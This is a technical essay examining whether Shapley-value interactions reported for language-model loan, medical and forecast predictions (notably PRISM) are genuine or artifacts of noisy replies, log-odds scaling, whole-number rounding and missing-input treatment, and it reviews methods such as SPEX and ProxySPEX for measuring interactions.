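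*llmSHAP* explains why Shapley values may not add up to the usual total when a model's replies vary. The calculation adds the value of each partial set of factors in one place and subtracts it in another. If the model answers afresh each time, the two values can differ, leaving a remainder. Saving the first answer for each set and reusing it restores the usual total.

Saving the answers doesn't prevent false interactions, though, because any error in a saved answer becomes part of the function that the Shapley values explain. For example, a two-factor model with no interaction might add 0.4 to the log-odds for a large loan and subtract 0.4 for a high income. The four log-odds should then be −1.5 with neither factor known, −1.1 with the loan, −1.9 with the income and −1.5 with both. If random error makes the saved answer for both −1.7, the four numbers are the same as in the earlier example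 with an interaction of −0.2, and the Shapley values still add up exactly.

Such errors should mostly average out over many borrowers if the model answers separately for each one. They are a bigger problem for the smallest cells and for comparisons between individuals.

### Equal averages with interactions behind them

Interactions can also be present when the averages show no gap. In Molnar and colleagues' simulated example, which they use to warn against averaging effects, the outcome depends on three factors between −1 and 1:

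Y = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂ (only if X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

A one-unit rise in X₂ lowers the outcome by 6 when X₃ is negative and raises it by 6 otherwise. X₃ is negative in half of the cases, so a random forest trained on 1,000 cases estimates an almost flat average effect of X₂.

The same function shows how much the choice of groups matters for conditioned Shapley averages. Use a reference instance in which X₂ is 0 and X₃ is negative, and leave out the noise. For cases where X₂ is 0.5, the Shapley value of X₂ is −3 if X₃ is negative and 0 if it isn't. Grouping by X₃ reveals the interaction immediately. Grouping by X₁ gives an average of −1.5 in every group, because X₁ has nothing to do with it. (The value of 0 is misleading in its own right, since raising X₂ from 0 to 0.5 increases the prediction by 3 for those cases.)

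Even grouping by the right factor can fail if two interactions work in opposite directions. Suppose that a $30,000 loan adds 0.4 to the log-odds of default for a typical borrower. An income of $120,000 reduces this effect by 0.2, and a mortgage increases it by 0.4. There are no other interactions. The Shapley value of the loan includes half of each change:

| Borrower | Shapley value of the $30,000 loan |
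|---|---|
| Earns $60,000, no mortgage | 0.4 |
| Earns $60,000, mortgage | 0.6 |
| Earns $120,000, no mortgage | 0.3 |
| Earns $120,000, mortgage | 0.5 |

If 20% of the people on $60,000 have a mortgage and 70% of the people on $120,000 do, both groups have an average of 0.44. Comparing only the averages would miss the interaction between loan and income, which makes a large loan less risky for the higher earners. Examining the individual values would reveal that something else affects the attributions, because they differ among people with the same loan and income.

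### PRISM's individual cases

PRISM's case tables list attributions for four people in each of four datasets. As explained earlier, a main effect could account for the change of sign in the attribution for ST depression, the electrocardiogram reading. All four heart patients fit that explanation:

| ST depression | Attribution |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.59 |
| 0.2 | −0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 (reference) | 0 by definition |
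| 1.5 | 0.44 |

The attribution rises steadily with the reading, as it would if higher readings simply meant more risk, so we can't learn anything about interactions from these cases.

Nan and colleagues also see interactions in their apple-price forecasts, where production had an attribution of 1.76 for Honeycrisp apples and −0.74 for Granny Smith. They describe "identical features" as changing sign when the surrounding evidence changes, but only the factor's name is the same in both cases. In the Honeycrisp summary, production is forecast to fall by about 17%, from 33.6 million bushels to 27.7 million. In the Granny Smith summary, it is forecast to rise slightly. A smaller harvest raises prices and a larger one lowers them, so the change in sign doesn't require an interaction.

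The two summaries match more closely on costs. Both report expensive labour and a 92% rise in the price of fertiliser over the past decade, yet the attribution is 0.26 for Honeycrisp and −0.37 for Granny Smith. But the Granny Smith summary adds that prices for packed apples had fallen by 45% over the season, which a model might reasonably take as a sign of further weakness.

They also find interactions in a single football match, writing that home advantage counts for less when key midfielders are missing. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one set of attributions can't show such an interaction. Home advantage also wasn't one of the five factors that received an attribution.

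The better evidence comes from people who share exactly the same feature value, because a main effect could not explain a difference between their attributions. In the stroke data, having heart disease contributed 0.66 for an 82-year-old smoker with hypertension and 1.17 for a 68-year-old former smoker without hypertension. Perhaps heart disease adds less to the predicted risk of someone who already has several other risk factors.

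Across the four datasets, 17 values that differ from the reference appear in more than one person's table. These are some of them:

| Value | Prediction | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Stroke | 0.66, 1.17 |
| Executive or manager | High income | 0.49, 0.99 |
| Mortgage | Loan default | 0.00, 0.00, 0.42 |
| FICO score of 710–740 | Loan default | −0.41, −0.77 |
| Hypertension | Stroke | 1.64, 1.41 |
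| 60-month loan | Loan default | 0.45, 0.51 |
| Chest pain during exercise | Heart disease | 0.89, 0.87 |
| 60 working hours a week | High income | 0.54, 0.53 |

The attributions differ most for the first four values, by 0.36 to 0.51. For the other 13, including those not shown, they differ by less than 0.25, and often by almost nothing.

This pattern fits a model with a few strong interactions. It also fits a model with no interactions whose replies usually agree but sometimes add or drop a whole point (at least 0.41 in log-odds, on the conversion used earlier). The mortgage values look particularly like the second case, with two people at zero and one at about a single point. But if such jumps were very common, we would expect more of them among the other 13 values. Nan and colleagues chose these people as illustrations, so they may not be representative.

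Borrowing $10,000 instead of the typical $20,000 lowered the log-odds of default by 0.38 for one person, but borrowing only $1,500 made no difference for another. A main effect alone could explain this only if a fairly small loan reduced the risk and a tiny one didn't. An interaction or an inconsistent reply seems more likely. Asking the model about the same two borrowers several more times would help show which it was.

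## Whether the probability scale or missing inputs create false interactions

A gap between cells could mislead even if everyone in a cell had the same income and the language model never varied its replies. Computing Shapley values requires choosing a scale for adding up effects and a way to deal with missing factors, and either choice can make factors seem to interact.

### Adding up in probability or in log-odds

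Suppose a model adds five percentage points to every borrower's risk of default when the loan is large. One borrower's risk rises from 10% to 15% and another's from 45% to 50%. In probability, the loan has the same effect on both. In log-odds, the first rise is 0.46 and the second is 0.20, so the loan's effect interacts with the borrower's other details. Conversely, a loan that adds 0.46 to every borrower's log-odds raises the first borrower's risk from 10% to 15% but the second's from 45% to about 57%.

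*Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) makes the same point about medicine, where a treatment that changes every patient's log-odds equally will change their risks by different amounts. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, in log probability and in log-odds.

In the two-factor loan example, the larger loan raises the risk by 6.7 percentage points for someone earning $60,000 and by 2.4 points for someone earning $120,000. If we delete the interaction term from the equation, the increases are 6.7 and 5.2 points. About a third of the original difference between the two increases therefore comes from the probability scale alone.

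Some interactions appear on both the log-odds and probability scales. The same equation makes the larger loan riskier for someone earning $60,000 and safer for someone earning $240,000. Converting log-odds to probabilities never changes the direction of an effect, so this reversal remains. But the averages that Nan and colleagues single out contain no reversal. Large loans raise the predicted risk at every income level, and high incomes lower it for both loan sizes. Only the size of the effect differs, and that difference depends on the scale.

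A model's equation sometimes determines which scale to use. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) studies models that predict the time until an event such as death. It finds that only the logarithm of the hazard (the momentary risk of the event) shows the true interactions without distortion, although doctors may find survival probabilities more useful. In these models, effects multiply the hazard, so they add on the log scale. Log-odds have the same advantage for logistic regression. A language model that writes a number has no such equation, so using log-odds for it is a convention. Oh reports effects on classifiers in probability, which a borrower would probably find easier to understand.

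### Whether the scale explains PRISM's averages

Converting probabilities to log-odds can create a false interaction if the language model adjusts risk by percentage points. Suppose a high income always lowers the risk by five points. Someone with a small loan might go from 15% to 10%, and someone with a large loan from 30% to 25%. The changes in log-odds are −0.46 and −0.25, so a high income would seem to matter less for large loans. PRISM found the opposite pattern, with averages of −0.26 for small loans and −0.65 for large ones.

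The averages for loan amount don't fit this explanation either. Five extra percentage points of risk are a larger increase in log-odds when the starting risk is low, so the highest earners should have the highest attribution for a large loan, but they had the lowest.

The order reverses above 50%, but there a five-point fall in risk equals a fall of 0.65 in log-odds only if the risk drops from about 94% to 89%. Two of the four loans that Nan and colleagues describe in full had predicted risks above 50%, at 70% and 81%, and both borrowers earned less than $50,000. It is unlikely that people earning over $120,000 typically had risks above 90%.

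The objection works better if the model adjusts risk proportionally. Suppose a high income cuts any risk by a fifth. A risk of 10% falls to 8%, a change of −0.25 in log-odds, and a risk of 30% falls to 24%, a change of −0.31. PRISM's averages differ in the same direction, but by far more. Cutting a risk by a fifth lowers its log-odds by 0.65 only if the risk starts at about 73%. Proportional adjustment may have contributed a little to the gap, but adjusting by a fixed number of percentage points would have reduced it.

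### Whole-number scores

The table version of PRISM has a more serious problem because it uses whole-number scores from 1 to 10 from the model. Nan and colleagues do not explain how they convert these scores to log-odds. If they divide by ten, as assumed earlier, moving from 1 to 2 raises the log-odds by 0.81, but moving from 4 to 5 raises them by only 0.41.

Rounding can create an interaction by itself. Imagine that the model forms a precise score, adds 0.4 for a large loan, subtracts 0.4 for a high income, and then rounds to a whole number:

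| Borrower | Typical borrower at 2.3 | Rounded | Typical borrower at 2.7 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2.3 | 2 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Large loan | 2.7 | 3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| High income | 1.9 | 2 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Both | 2.3 | 2 | 2.7 | 3 |

If the typical borrower starts at 2.3, the large loan adds a point at a typical income and nothing at a high income. If the typical borrower starts at 2.7, the loan adds nothing at a typical income and a point at a high one. Rounding has created interactions in opposite directions from the same simple rule. These interactions should largely cancel over many borrowers whose other details put them at different points between whole numbers. They may not cancel completely in PRISM, because every borrower's smallest background sets produce someone very similar to the same typical borrower.

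Errors at the bottom of the scale are more troublesome because they all go the same way. Suppose a high income lowers the log-odds by about 0.59 for everyone, so there is no interaction. A small-loan borrower's risk falls from 12% to 7%, and a large-loan borrower's falls from 27% to 17%. The model can't give a score below 1, so the first borrower gets a 1 both times, while the second goes from 3 to 2. High income then appears to have no effect on the small-loan borrower's risk and to lower the large-loan borrower's log-odds by 0.54.

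Such a floor would produce both parts of PRISM's result. In the same example, the large loan raises the score from 1 to 3 without the high income, which adds 1.35 to the log-odds, but only from 1 to 2 with it, which adds 0.81. Before rounding, the loan adds about 1.0 in both cases. High earners would therefore have lower attributions for loan amount. The Shapley values would correctly describe an interaction in the scores, but that interaction would come from the answer format. How much this matters depends on how often the model gave a score of 1, which Nan and colleagues do not report.

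One of the published loans suggests that this happened. A borrower who wanted $1,500 had an attribution of −0.77 for a good credit score, close to the 0.81 gap between scores of 2 and 1. If most of those comparisons ended at 1, other favourable details would have had little room to lower the score further. This may partly explain why borrowing so little had no effect for this person, but it can't explain the comparisons in which the good credit score was missing.

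### Attributions of exactly zero

Of the 18 zeros among the attributions for the four published loans, half are correct because the borrower's value for that feature is the same as the typical borrower's. In the other nine cases the values differ, sometimes only slightly. For example, one borrower earned $55,000 instead of $60,000, and another used 29% of their available credit instead of 30%.

Other zeros are harder to explain this way. One borrower's debt-to-income ratio of 0.17 had an attribution of zero, while another's ratio of 0.25, which is closer to the typical 0.35, had an attribution of −0.08. That is the average we would get if the score fell from 2 to 1 in one of the ten comparisons and stayed the same in the others. A zero may therefore mean that the effect was too small to change the score in any comparison.

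An income of $65,000 had an attribution of −0.27, which would result if the score fell from 3 to 2 in five of the ten comparisons. This could mean that income matters only alongside certain other details, but it could equally mean that income has a small, constant effect that changed the rounded score half the time.

### Four ways to treat a missing factor

Suppose we know that someone wants $30,000 but not what they earn. A value function has to produce a prediction anyway, and there are four common approaches:

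| Treatment | Income given to the model |
|---|---|
| Reference instance | $60,000, the typical income |
| Random substitution ("interventional") | Incomes of randomly chosen borrowers, with the predictions averaged |
| Inference from known factors ("observational") | Incomes of people who borrow about $30,000, with the predictions averaged |
| Omission | None |

The first two are closely related. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) points out that the Shapley values from random substitution are the average of those from many reference instances. In the two-factor loan example, the $30,000 loan to someone earning $120,000 had a Shapley value of 0.3 when the reference income was $60,000. It would be 0.2 with a reference income of $120,000, and 0.25 with an equal mix of the two. If the model has no interactions, the loan's Shapley value for each reference doesn't depend on the applicant's income, so the average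 doesn't either.

Both approaches can create unlikely borrowers, such as someone with an excellent credit score and a 20% interest rate. A model's answers about such people may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. Inference avoids this problem by using only plausible combinations, but the researcher has to estimate which values go together. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), researchers once regarded random substitution as a convenient approximation to inference. Some later argued that random substitution was better because it always gives zero credit to a factor the model doesn't use. The paper mainly uses inference, which can give an unused factor credit for the information it carries about other factors.

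The choice of how to replace missing inputs doesn't always matter. Sarpong and Commey note that random substitution and inference give the same values when the factors are independent. For a linear model, random substitution also gives the same values as a reference instance with average values.

Enouen and Liu (2025) warn in *InstaSHAP* that a reference instance hides the interactions of any factor whose real value equals the reference value. Such matches are rare for continuous numbers but common for categories. All four published PRISM loans went to people with two or fewer credit inquiries, the same as the typical borrower, so these loans can't show whether inquiries interact with anything.

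### How inference makes independent effects depend on each other

Correlated factors can appear to interact when inference fills in the missing values. Let L be the loan amount and I the income, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r, and that the model is

f = aL + bI

where a and b are fixed coefficients. There is no interaction. Under these assumptions, the best guess for income given only the loan is rL, and the best guess for the loan given only income is rI. The value function is therefore

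- neither known: 0
- loan known: aL + brL
- income known: bI + arI
- both known: aL + bI

If the loan comes first, the prediction changes by aL + brL, because the loan also carries news about income. If it comes second, the prediction changes by aL − arI, because income had already suggested what the loan might be. The Shapley value is the average:

φ_L = aL + r(bL − aI)/2

This depends on income unless r or a is zero. By the same steps, income's Shapley value is bI + r(aI − bL)/2, and the two values add up to aL + bI, as they should. Bordt and von Luxburg work through the case where a and b are both 1.

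For an example closer to lending, let a = 0.4, b = −0.4 and r = 0.5. The model adds 0.4 for a loan one standard deviation above average, whether the borrower's income is average or one standard deviation above it. But the loan's Shapley value is 0.3 at the average income and 0.2 at the higher one. A researcher comparing these values would conclude that a high income makes large loans less risky, as Nan and colleagues did.

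The mistake would show in the Shapley values for income. For someone whose income is one standard deviation above average, income has a value of −0.4 when the loan is one standard deviation below average and −0.2 when the loan is one standard deviation above. Income seems to protect people less when they borrow more, whereas in PRISM's averages it protected them more.

This difference follows from the formulas. When one factor raises the risk and the other lowers it, correlation pushes their Shapley values in opposite directions. For example, if the loan's Shapley value falls as income rises, income's Shapley value rises with the loan. A real interaction between loan and income is split equally between them, so for people with high incomes and large loans, both Shapley values fall or both rise. In PRISM's check, both fell. A linear model that infers missing factors can't produce both results,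 whatever the correlation. The table version of PRISM also gives the model an input value for every factor, so there should be nothing for it to infer.

### Leaving details out of a prompt

Leaving inputs out is the easiest option with a language model, because a prompt doesn't need to mention every detail. PRISM's text version does this. But if the prompt mentions only a $30,000 loan, the model may predict as if the borrower earns more than average. Its predictions would resemble those made by inferring the missing income from the loan, using whatever correlations the model learned in training. The loan's Shapley value could then vary with income even if the model treats the two separately when the prompt gives both. The researcher can't easily check this, because the implied income is never written down.

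The absence of a detail can also affect the prediction, which is why Nan and colleagues introduced the reference instance. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount w to the log-odds whenever anything is unknown. With two factors, this lowers each Shapley value by w/2 for every borrower, so it doesn't create a gap between cells. But it changes the pair's interaction score by −w, because w is added to three of the four predictions, all except the one from the complete record. Omitting details can therefore create a false interaction score even when the conditioned averages look normal.

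The wording of PRISM's prompts for apple prices and football matches may limit the guessing. In those prompts, the model gives a score based on the background information, then receives the new factor and gives a second score. It must repeat its original estimate unless the new information "directly influences" it. This instruction should discourage the model from drawing indirect conclusions, such as inferring a team's form from its injuries. It also encourages attributions of exactly zero, like those for external conditions in the Manchester City match and for imports and exports in the Honeycrisp forecast.

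### What each treatment is good for

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared random substitution with inference on LendingClub loans. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and computed each applicant's Shapley values both ways. They then set up to ten factors to their averages, one at a time in order of Shapley value, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further when the order came from random substitution. Inference had given some of the credit to factors that were correlated with important ones but had little effect on the model's output.

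The design nearly guarantees this result. For a linear model, the Shapley value from random substitution is the coefficient times the factor's distance from its average. This equals the drop in log-odds when the factor moves to its average, so no other ranking could lower them faster. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation. The experiment still illustrates well what a refused applicant would need to know about the lender's model. It can't show how either method handles interactions, because the model adds its effects in log-odds.

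In another example, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from health records of 25,535 people, using a linear model that left out body mass index. Random substitution gave body mass index a Shapley value of zero. Inference gave it some of the credit, because it is correlated with factors that the model did use. They suggest that this could help detect bias, since a model may rely on stand-ins for a sensitive characteristic that its designers deliberately excluded. (They add that a simple analysis of correlations would also find stand-ins.)

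Inference did better than random substitution when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a model that tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by inference-based Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than random substitution did. But random substitution also worked well with a different linear model that spreads its weight across correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, while the inference calculations took six hours.

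The question about PRISM is whether a language model's predictions contain an interaction, so it is better to fill in missing inputs from a reference instance or by random substitution. Inferring the missing inputs from the known ones would be more suitable for asking what we can learn about the predicted risk from a borrower's income when the loan amount is unknown.

### Joint effects and shared information

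Enouen and Liu prefer inference because they want explanations to reflect how real data behave. They acknowledge that it mixes synergistic interactions, where factors have a joint effect beyond their separate ones, with redundant interactions, where factors carry some of the same information. Shapley values can't distinguish the two.

They call an interaction synergistic if the pair's component tends to rise and fall with the model's output across the data, and redundant if it tends to move in the opposite direction. For the model L + I with positively correlated factors, the pair's component comes from inferring one factor from the other. It equals −r(L + I), which moves against the output, so the check correctly classifies it as shared information.

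But the check labels the interaction in the lending example synergistic, even though the model only adds two effects. The output there is 0.4L − 0.4I and the correlation is 0.5, so the pair's component is 0.2L − 0.2I, which moves exactly with the output. The label makes sense as a statement about information. Large loans tend to go to people with high incomes, so the two effects partly cancel, and either factor alone explains only a quarter of the variation in predictions, while both together explain all of it. The label does not mean that income changes the effect of the loan.

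A real interaction can also be mistaken for redundancy. Enouen and Liu analyse the function x + xy, where x and y are standardised, jointly normal and have correlation ρ. The covariance between the pair's component and the output is 1 − 4ρ². When ρ is above 0.5 or below −0.5, the covariance is negative because the information x and y share outweighs their joint effect. The interaction then counts as redundant, although the function still multiplies x by y.

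Their other test, which is more useful here, checks whether an additive model, with a separate curve for each factor and no interactions, can match the original model's accuracy or predictions. An additive model can reproduce 0.4L − 0.4I exactly, however strong the correlation, but it can reproduce x + xy only if x and y are perfectly correlated.

On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, an additive model left 17.4% of the variation in demand unexplained, and a neural network left 6.6%. Adding a few interactions to the additive model reduced its figure to 6.2%. One of the most important was between the hour and whether it was a working day. This is a real joint effect, because people ride at different times at weekends, so the effect of the hour depends on the type of day.

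Enouen and Liu use a dataset of forest plots as their example of shared information. Altitude and soil type both help predict which tree species grows on a plot, and they are strongly correlated because alpine soils occur only at high altitudes. An additive model predicted the species correctly on 72.4% of plots, compared with 80.4% for a neural network and 82.2% for an additive model with selected interactions. If the factors only shared information, the model without interactions should have done about as well as the other two. Some factors probably have joint effects too, though these figures don't show whether altitude and soil type are among them.

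## How much interaction language models' outputs contain

Enouen and Liu checked how well a model without interactions could imitate another model, and the same check works for language models. If the imitation is close, attributing the output to single factors leaves out little of the model's behavior. Most researchers who have tried this hide parts of a text and record how the output changes, so their results are about words and sentences rather than loan amounts and incomes.

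### Scoring an additive fit

The usual score is R-squared, which this literature calls *faithfulness*. Let f(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in S are known, and let g(S) be the output that the explanation predicts. Then

R² = 1 − Σ (g(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the average output and both sums run over every combination of known and hidden inputs, or over a random sample if there are too many. A score of 1 means that the explanation reproduces every output. A score of 0 means that it does no better than predicting the average every time, and there is no lower limit.

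In the two-factor loan example, the four log-odds are −1.5, −1.1, −1.9 and −1.7. The best additive fit misses each by 0.05 and has an R-squared of 0.97, even though the higher income halves the effect of the larger loan. A high R-squared therefore means that interactions are small compared with the main effects, but they may still matter to a particular borrower.

Correct Shapley values can score below zero. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds only if the loan is large, the income is low and the term is long. For a borrower with all three, each factor's Shapley value is 1/3.

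| Factors known | Model's output | Sum of their Shapley values | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Any one | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Any two | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values add up to exactly the right total when all three factors are known, as designed, but their sums are too high for the six combinations where only one or two are known. Their R-squared is −0.90. The best additive fit has an R-squared of 0.43, but it predicts only half of this borrower's actual result.

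### Hiding words and sentences

In early work on pairs of words, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*) studied GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, on Wikipedia text. They blanked out each word in a pair, then both, and calculated how far the joint effect on the model's prediction of a target word differed from the sum of the separate effects. The interaction shrank as the two words got farther from each other and from the target word. In BERT, words with a close grammatical link interacted more than other words the same distance apart. Words within an idiom such as "break a leg" also tended to interact more strongly, though in GPT-2 this was clear only at longer distances.

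So the interaction between loan amount and income in a loan prompt might depend partly on how many lines separate them. But results for individual pairs don't show how much of a model's output comes from interactions overall.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) estimated that share. For film reviews, the value function was the score for "positive" from DistilBERT, a small text classifier, before conversion to a probability. For questions about a passage, they used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and measured how likely it was to repeat its original answer when some words or sentences were hidden. They fitted these outputs with single terms only, with pairs, and with larger groups, and tested each fit on 10,000 random combinations per text. The table shows average R-squared, with dashes where the calculation was too large.

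| Text | Single terms | With pairs | With triples | SPEX | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| Wikipedia questions, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | −1.09 |

In the shortest reviews, interactions accounted for about 16% of the variation in the output, and pairs alone explained most of that. In the questions from the HotpotQA dataset, interactions accounted for more than half, and even triples left a good deal unexplained. These questions require facts from more than one article, so a sentence may be useless to the model without another.

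Kang and colleagues say SHAP scores low because Shapley values only have to add up to the full output. Errors in estimating more than a thousand Shapley values at once may have further lowered the score for the longest reviews.

They also looked at one puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. Asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

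### How SPEX finds the large terms

SPEX rewrites the outputs as a sum of terms, one for each group of inputs, using a Fourier transform:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

The sum has one term for every group T of inputs, and a term changes sign each time one of its inputs becomes known. In the two-factor loan example, the constant is −1.55, the loan's term is −0.15, income's is 0.25 and the pair's is −0.05. With both factors known, the output is −1.55 + 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.05 = −1.7.

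Unlike the components described earlier, these terms average over all combinations of known and hidden inputs. They are useful here because each term's share of the variation is its square divided by the sum of the squares of all terms except the constant. The pair's share is 0.0025 out of 0.0875, or about 3%, which is the share the additive fit misses.

A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far too many to calculate. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few terms are large and that each of these involves only a few words. They hide words in a pattern that sorts all the terms into a few hundred groups, so that each measurement gives the sum of one group. If large terms are rare, many groups contain just one large term.

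To identify that term, Kang and colleagues repeat the measurements with certain words switched from hidden to visible or the reverse. The term's sign changes if it contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of sign changes reveals which words it contains. They choose the switches using an error-correcting code, like those used in digital communications, so that the term can still be identified when smaller terms make some of the signs wrong. They then subtract the terms they have found, which may leave other large terms alone in their groups, and repeat the process.

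With the settings behind the table, SPEX needs 21,504 queries for a text with 12–36 inputs and 43,008 for one with almost 2,000. This is efficient for a long text, but a loan with twelve factors has only 4,096 combinations, so testing every one would take fewer queries than SPEX. Kang and colleagues suggest fitting all the terms directly by regression when there are few inputs.

The assumption that few terms matter also holds less well for short inputs. SPEX used an average of 370 terms for reviews of 8–15 words, more than a third of those possible, but 82 for the longest reviews, a tiny fraction of the possible terms.

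### Fitting trees to the model's answers

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of queries to the language model by using a second model as a stand-in. They hide random selections of the inputs and record the language model's output each time. They then train boosted trees (as in LightGBM and XGBoost) to predict the output from the list of visible inputs, calculate the trees' Fourier terms and keep the largest. Optionally, they re-estimate those terms by regression on the recorded outputs if cross-validation shows that this reduces the error.

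The third step is arithmetic. Suppose a tree for the two-factor loan splits first on whether the loan amount is known and then on whether income is known. Without the loan amount, the outputs are −1.5 and −1.9, so their average is −1.7 and half the difference is 0.2. With it, the outputs are −1.1 and −1.7, so their average is −1.4 and half the difference is 0.3. Averaging −1.7 and −1.4 gives the constant, −1.55, and averaging 0.2 and 0.3 gives income's term, 0.25. Half the difference between −1.7 and −1.4 gives the loan amount's term, −0.15, and half the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 gives the pair's term, −0.05. For a collection of trees, each term is the sum of the corresponding terms from the individual trees.

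Butler and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of input:

| Input | Number of inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA questions | 64–128 sentences | A small Llama model |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 256–512 words | A small Llama model |
| Captioned photographs | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP, which matches images to text |

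ProxySPEX reconstructed the outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, an additive regression that sets small effects to zero. The additive fit stopped improving with more queries, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This suggests that the additive fit was limited by missing interactions, not just by a lack of data. On the reviews and photographs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, and about 200 terms were enough.

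That number of terms is small for a text of 300 words but not for a loan with 12 factors, where the constant, the single terms and the pairs come to only 79, and adding every triple makes 299. The saving in queries is more relevant. Butler and colleagues used at most 8n log₂ n queries for n inputs, which is about 344 for 12 factors, far below the earlier figure of 2,640 for measuring each pair separately. Their method needs fewer queries because each random combination helps to estimate every term.

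Trees are a good stand-in only if the smaller groups of inputs within a large interaction tend to have large effects too. To check this, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on reviews and captioned photographs until R-squared exceeded 0.9. They took the largest terms and removed one input at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest terms.

Single-input terms inflate the measure without showing anything about interactions, because removing their only input leaves the constant, which is nearly always large. In the paper's own illustration, the four largest terms are the constant, input 1, input 2, and the pair of inputs 1 and 3. The measure is 88% even though input 3 alone is not among those terms. A stricter version, which requires every smaller group to be large, fell somewhat as more terms were included, though the paper still describes it as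 strong support. The check also used only 20 samples and covered DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which writes answers as a chatbot does.

The trees can be inaccurate when this pattern doesn't hold. Butler and colleagues simulated functions made of ten five-way interactions, with no effects among smaller groups, and the trees reconstructed them poorly. The trees should be more accurate for a credit model whose interactions mostly modify ordinary main effects, like the one in the two-factor example.

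### Newer estimates of interactions

Work in 2026 has mostly made interactions easier to calculate. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression behind KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduces ProxySHAP, which fits trees to a model's outputs, as ProxySPEX does, but can then estimate and correct for what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated interaction indices more accurately than ProxySPEX. The correction helps most with fewer than 30 inputs, a range that includes typical loan records.

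Those tests included tables, but the predictions came from boosted trees and TabPFN, a neural network built for tabular data. As the paper acknowledges, trees have an advantage when approximating other trees, although ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of model. The results measure errors in estimating interactions, so they don't show how large the interactions are when a language model is given a table.

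*Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) tests whether interactions in models trained on tabular data are reproducible. It measures an interaction by setting two factors to chosen values and averaging the prediction over the other factors in the data, then checks whether the same interaction appears in a second trained model. An interaction that appears in only one model may be an accident of training.

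### From sentences to borrower details

The results for words and sentences are probably a poor guide to loans. "Fails" means something different after "never", and HotpotQA's questions are meant to require several facts at once, whereas an income of $120,000 means much the same on any application. Hiding inputs also has a different effect. A review with half its words blanked out is barely readable, but a loan application with half its details replaced by typical values usually still describes a plausible borrower. For both reasons, a language model's predictions about loans may be closer to additive than the outputs scored above.

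There are still reasons to expect some interaction. A language model may well compare the loan with the borrower's income, since lenders do, and rounding its answers to whole numbers can also create interactions. The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards, and larger models may combine details differently.

The nearest evidence on table-like inputs is in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026). Freedman and Toni asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models with 14 billion parameters to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on each of four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. A logistic regression that added up the differences between the two options' ratings predicted 80.4% of new choices. A second model, which allowed for interactions by giving every combination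 of differences its own probability, predicted 80.6%.

The comparison would miss the most familiar kind of interaction, so it is weaker evidence for additivity than it looks. Suppose efficacy matters more when a drug is safe. The same advantage in efficacy should then count for more between two safe drugs than between two unsafe ones. But safety is equal within each pair, so both pairs have the same differences. The second model treats them alike, and the interaction averages out. An interaction between loan amount and income could disappear in the same way if someone compared pairs of borrowers using only the differences between them.

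Freedman and Toni also asked for each choice 12 times, varying the order of the options and attributes, and took the most common answer. The additive model matched that answer for 87% of the problems, so interactions can have overturned only a minority of the choices. But a choice between two options can fail to reveal interactions that matter. For example, an interaction that raises a default probability from 10% to 20% would leave many choices unchanged but matter a great deal to a lender.

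Interactions are easier to find in a mock-jury experiment. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models judge 500 invented criminal cases while playing jurors with different political views. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants from backgrounds opposed to their own and more lenient on those from similar backgrounds, so the effect of a defendant's background depended on the juror. These were long written cases, and the prompts told the models what kind of person to imitate, which may have encouraged this interaction.

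No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted interaction terms to a language model's predictions from rows of a table. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make immigration decisions about people described by a set of attributes, but it focused on main effects and left interactions for future research.

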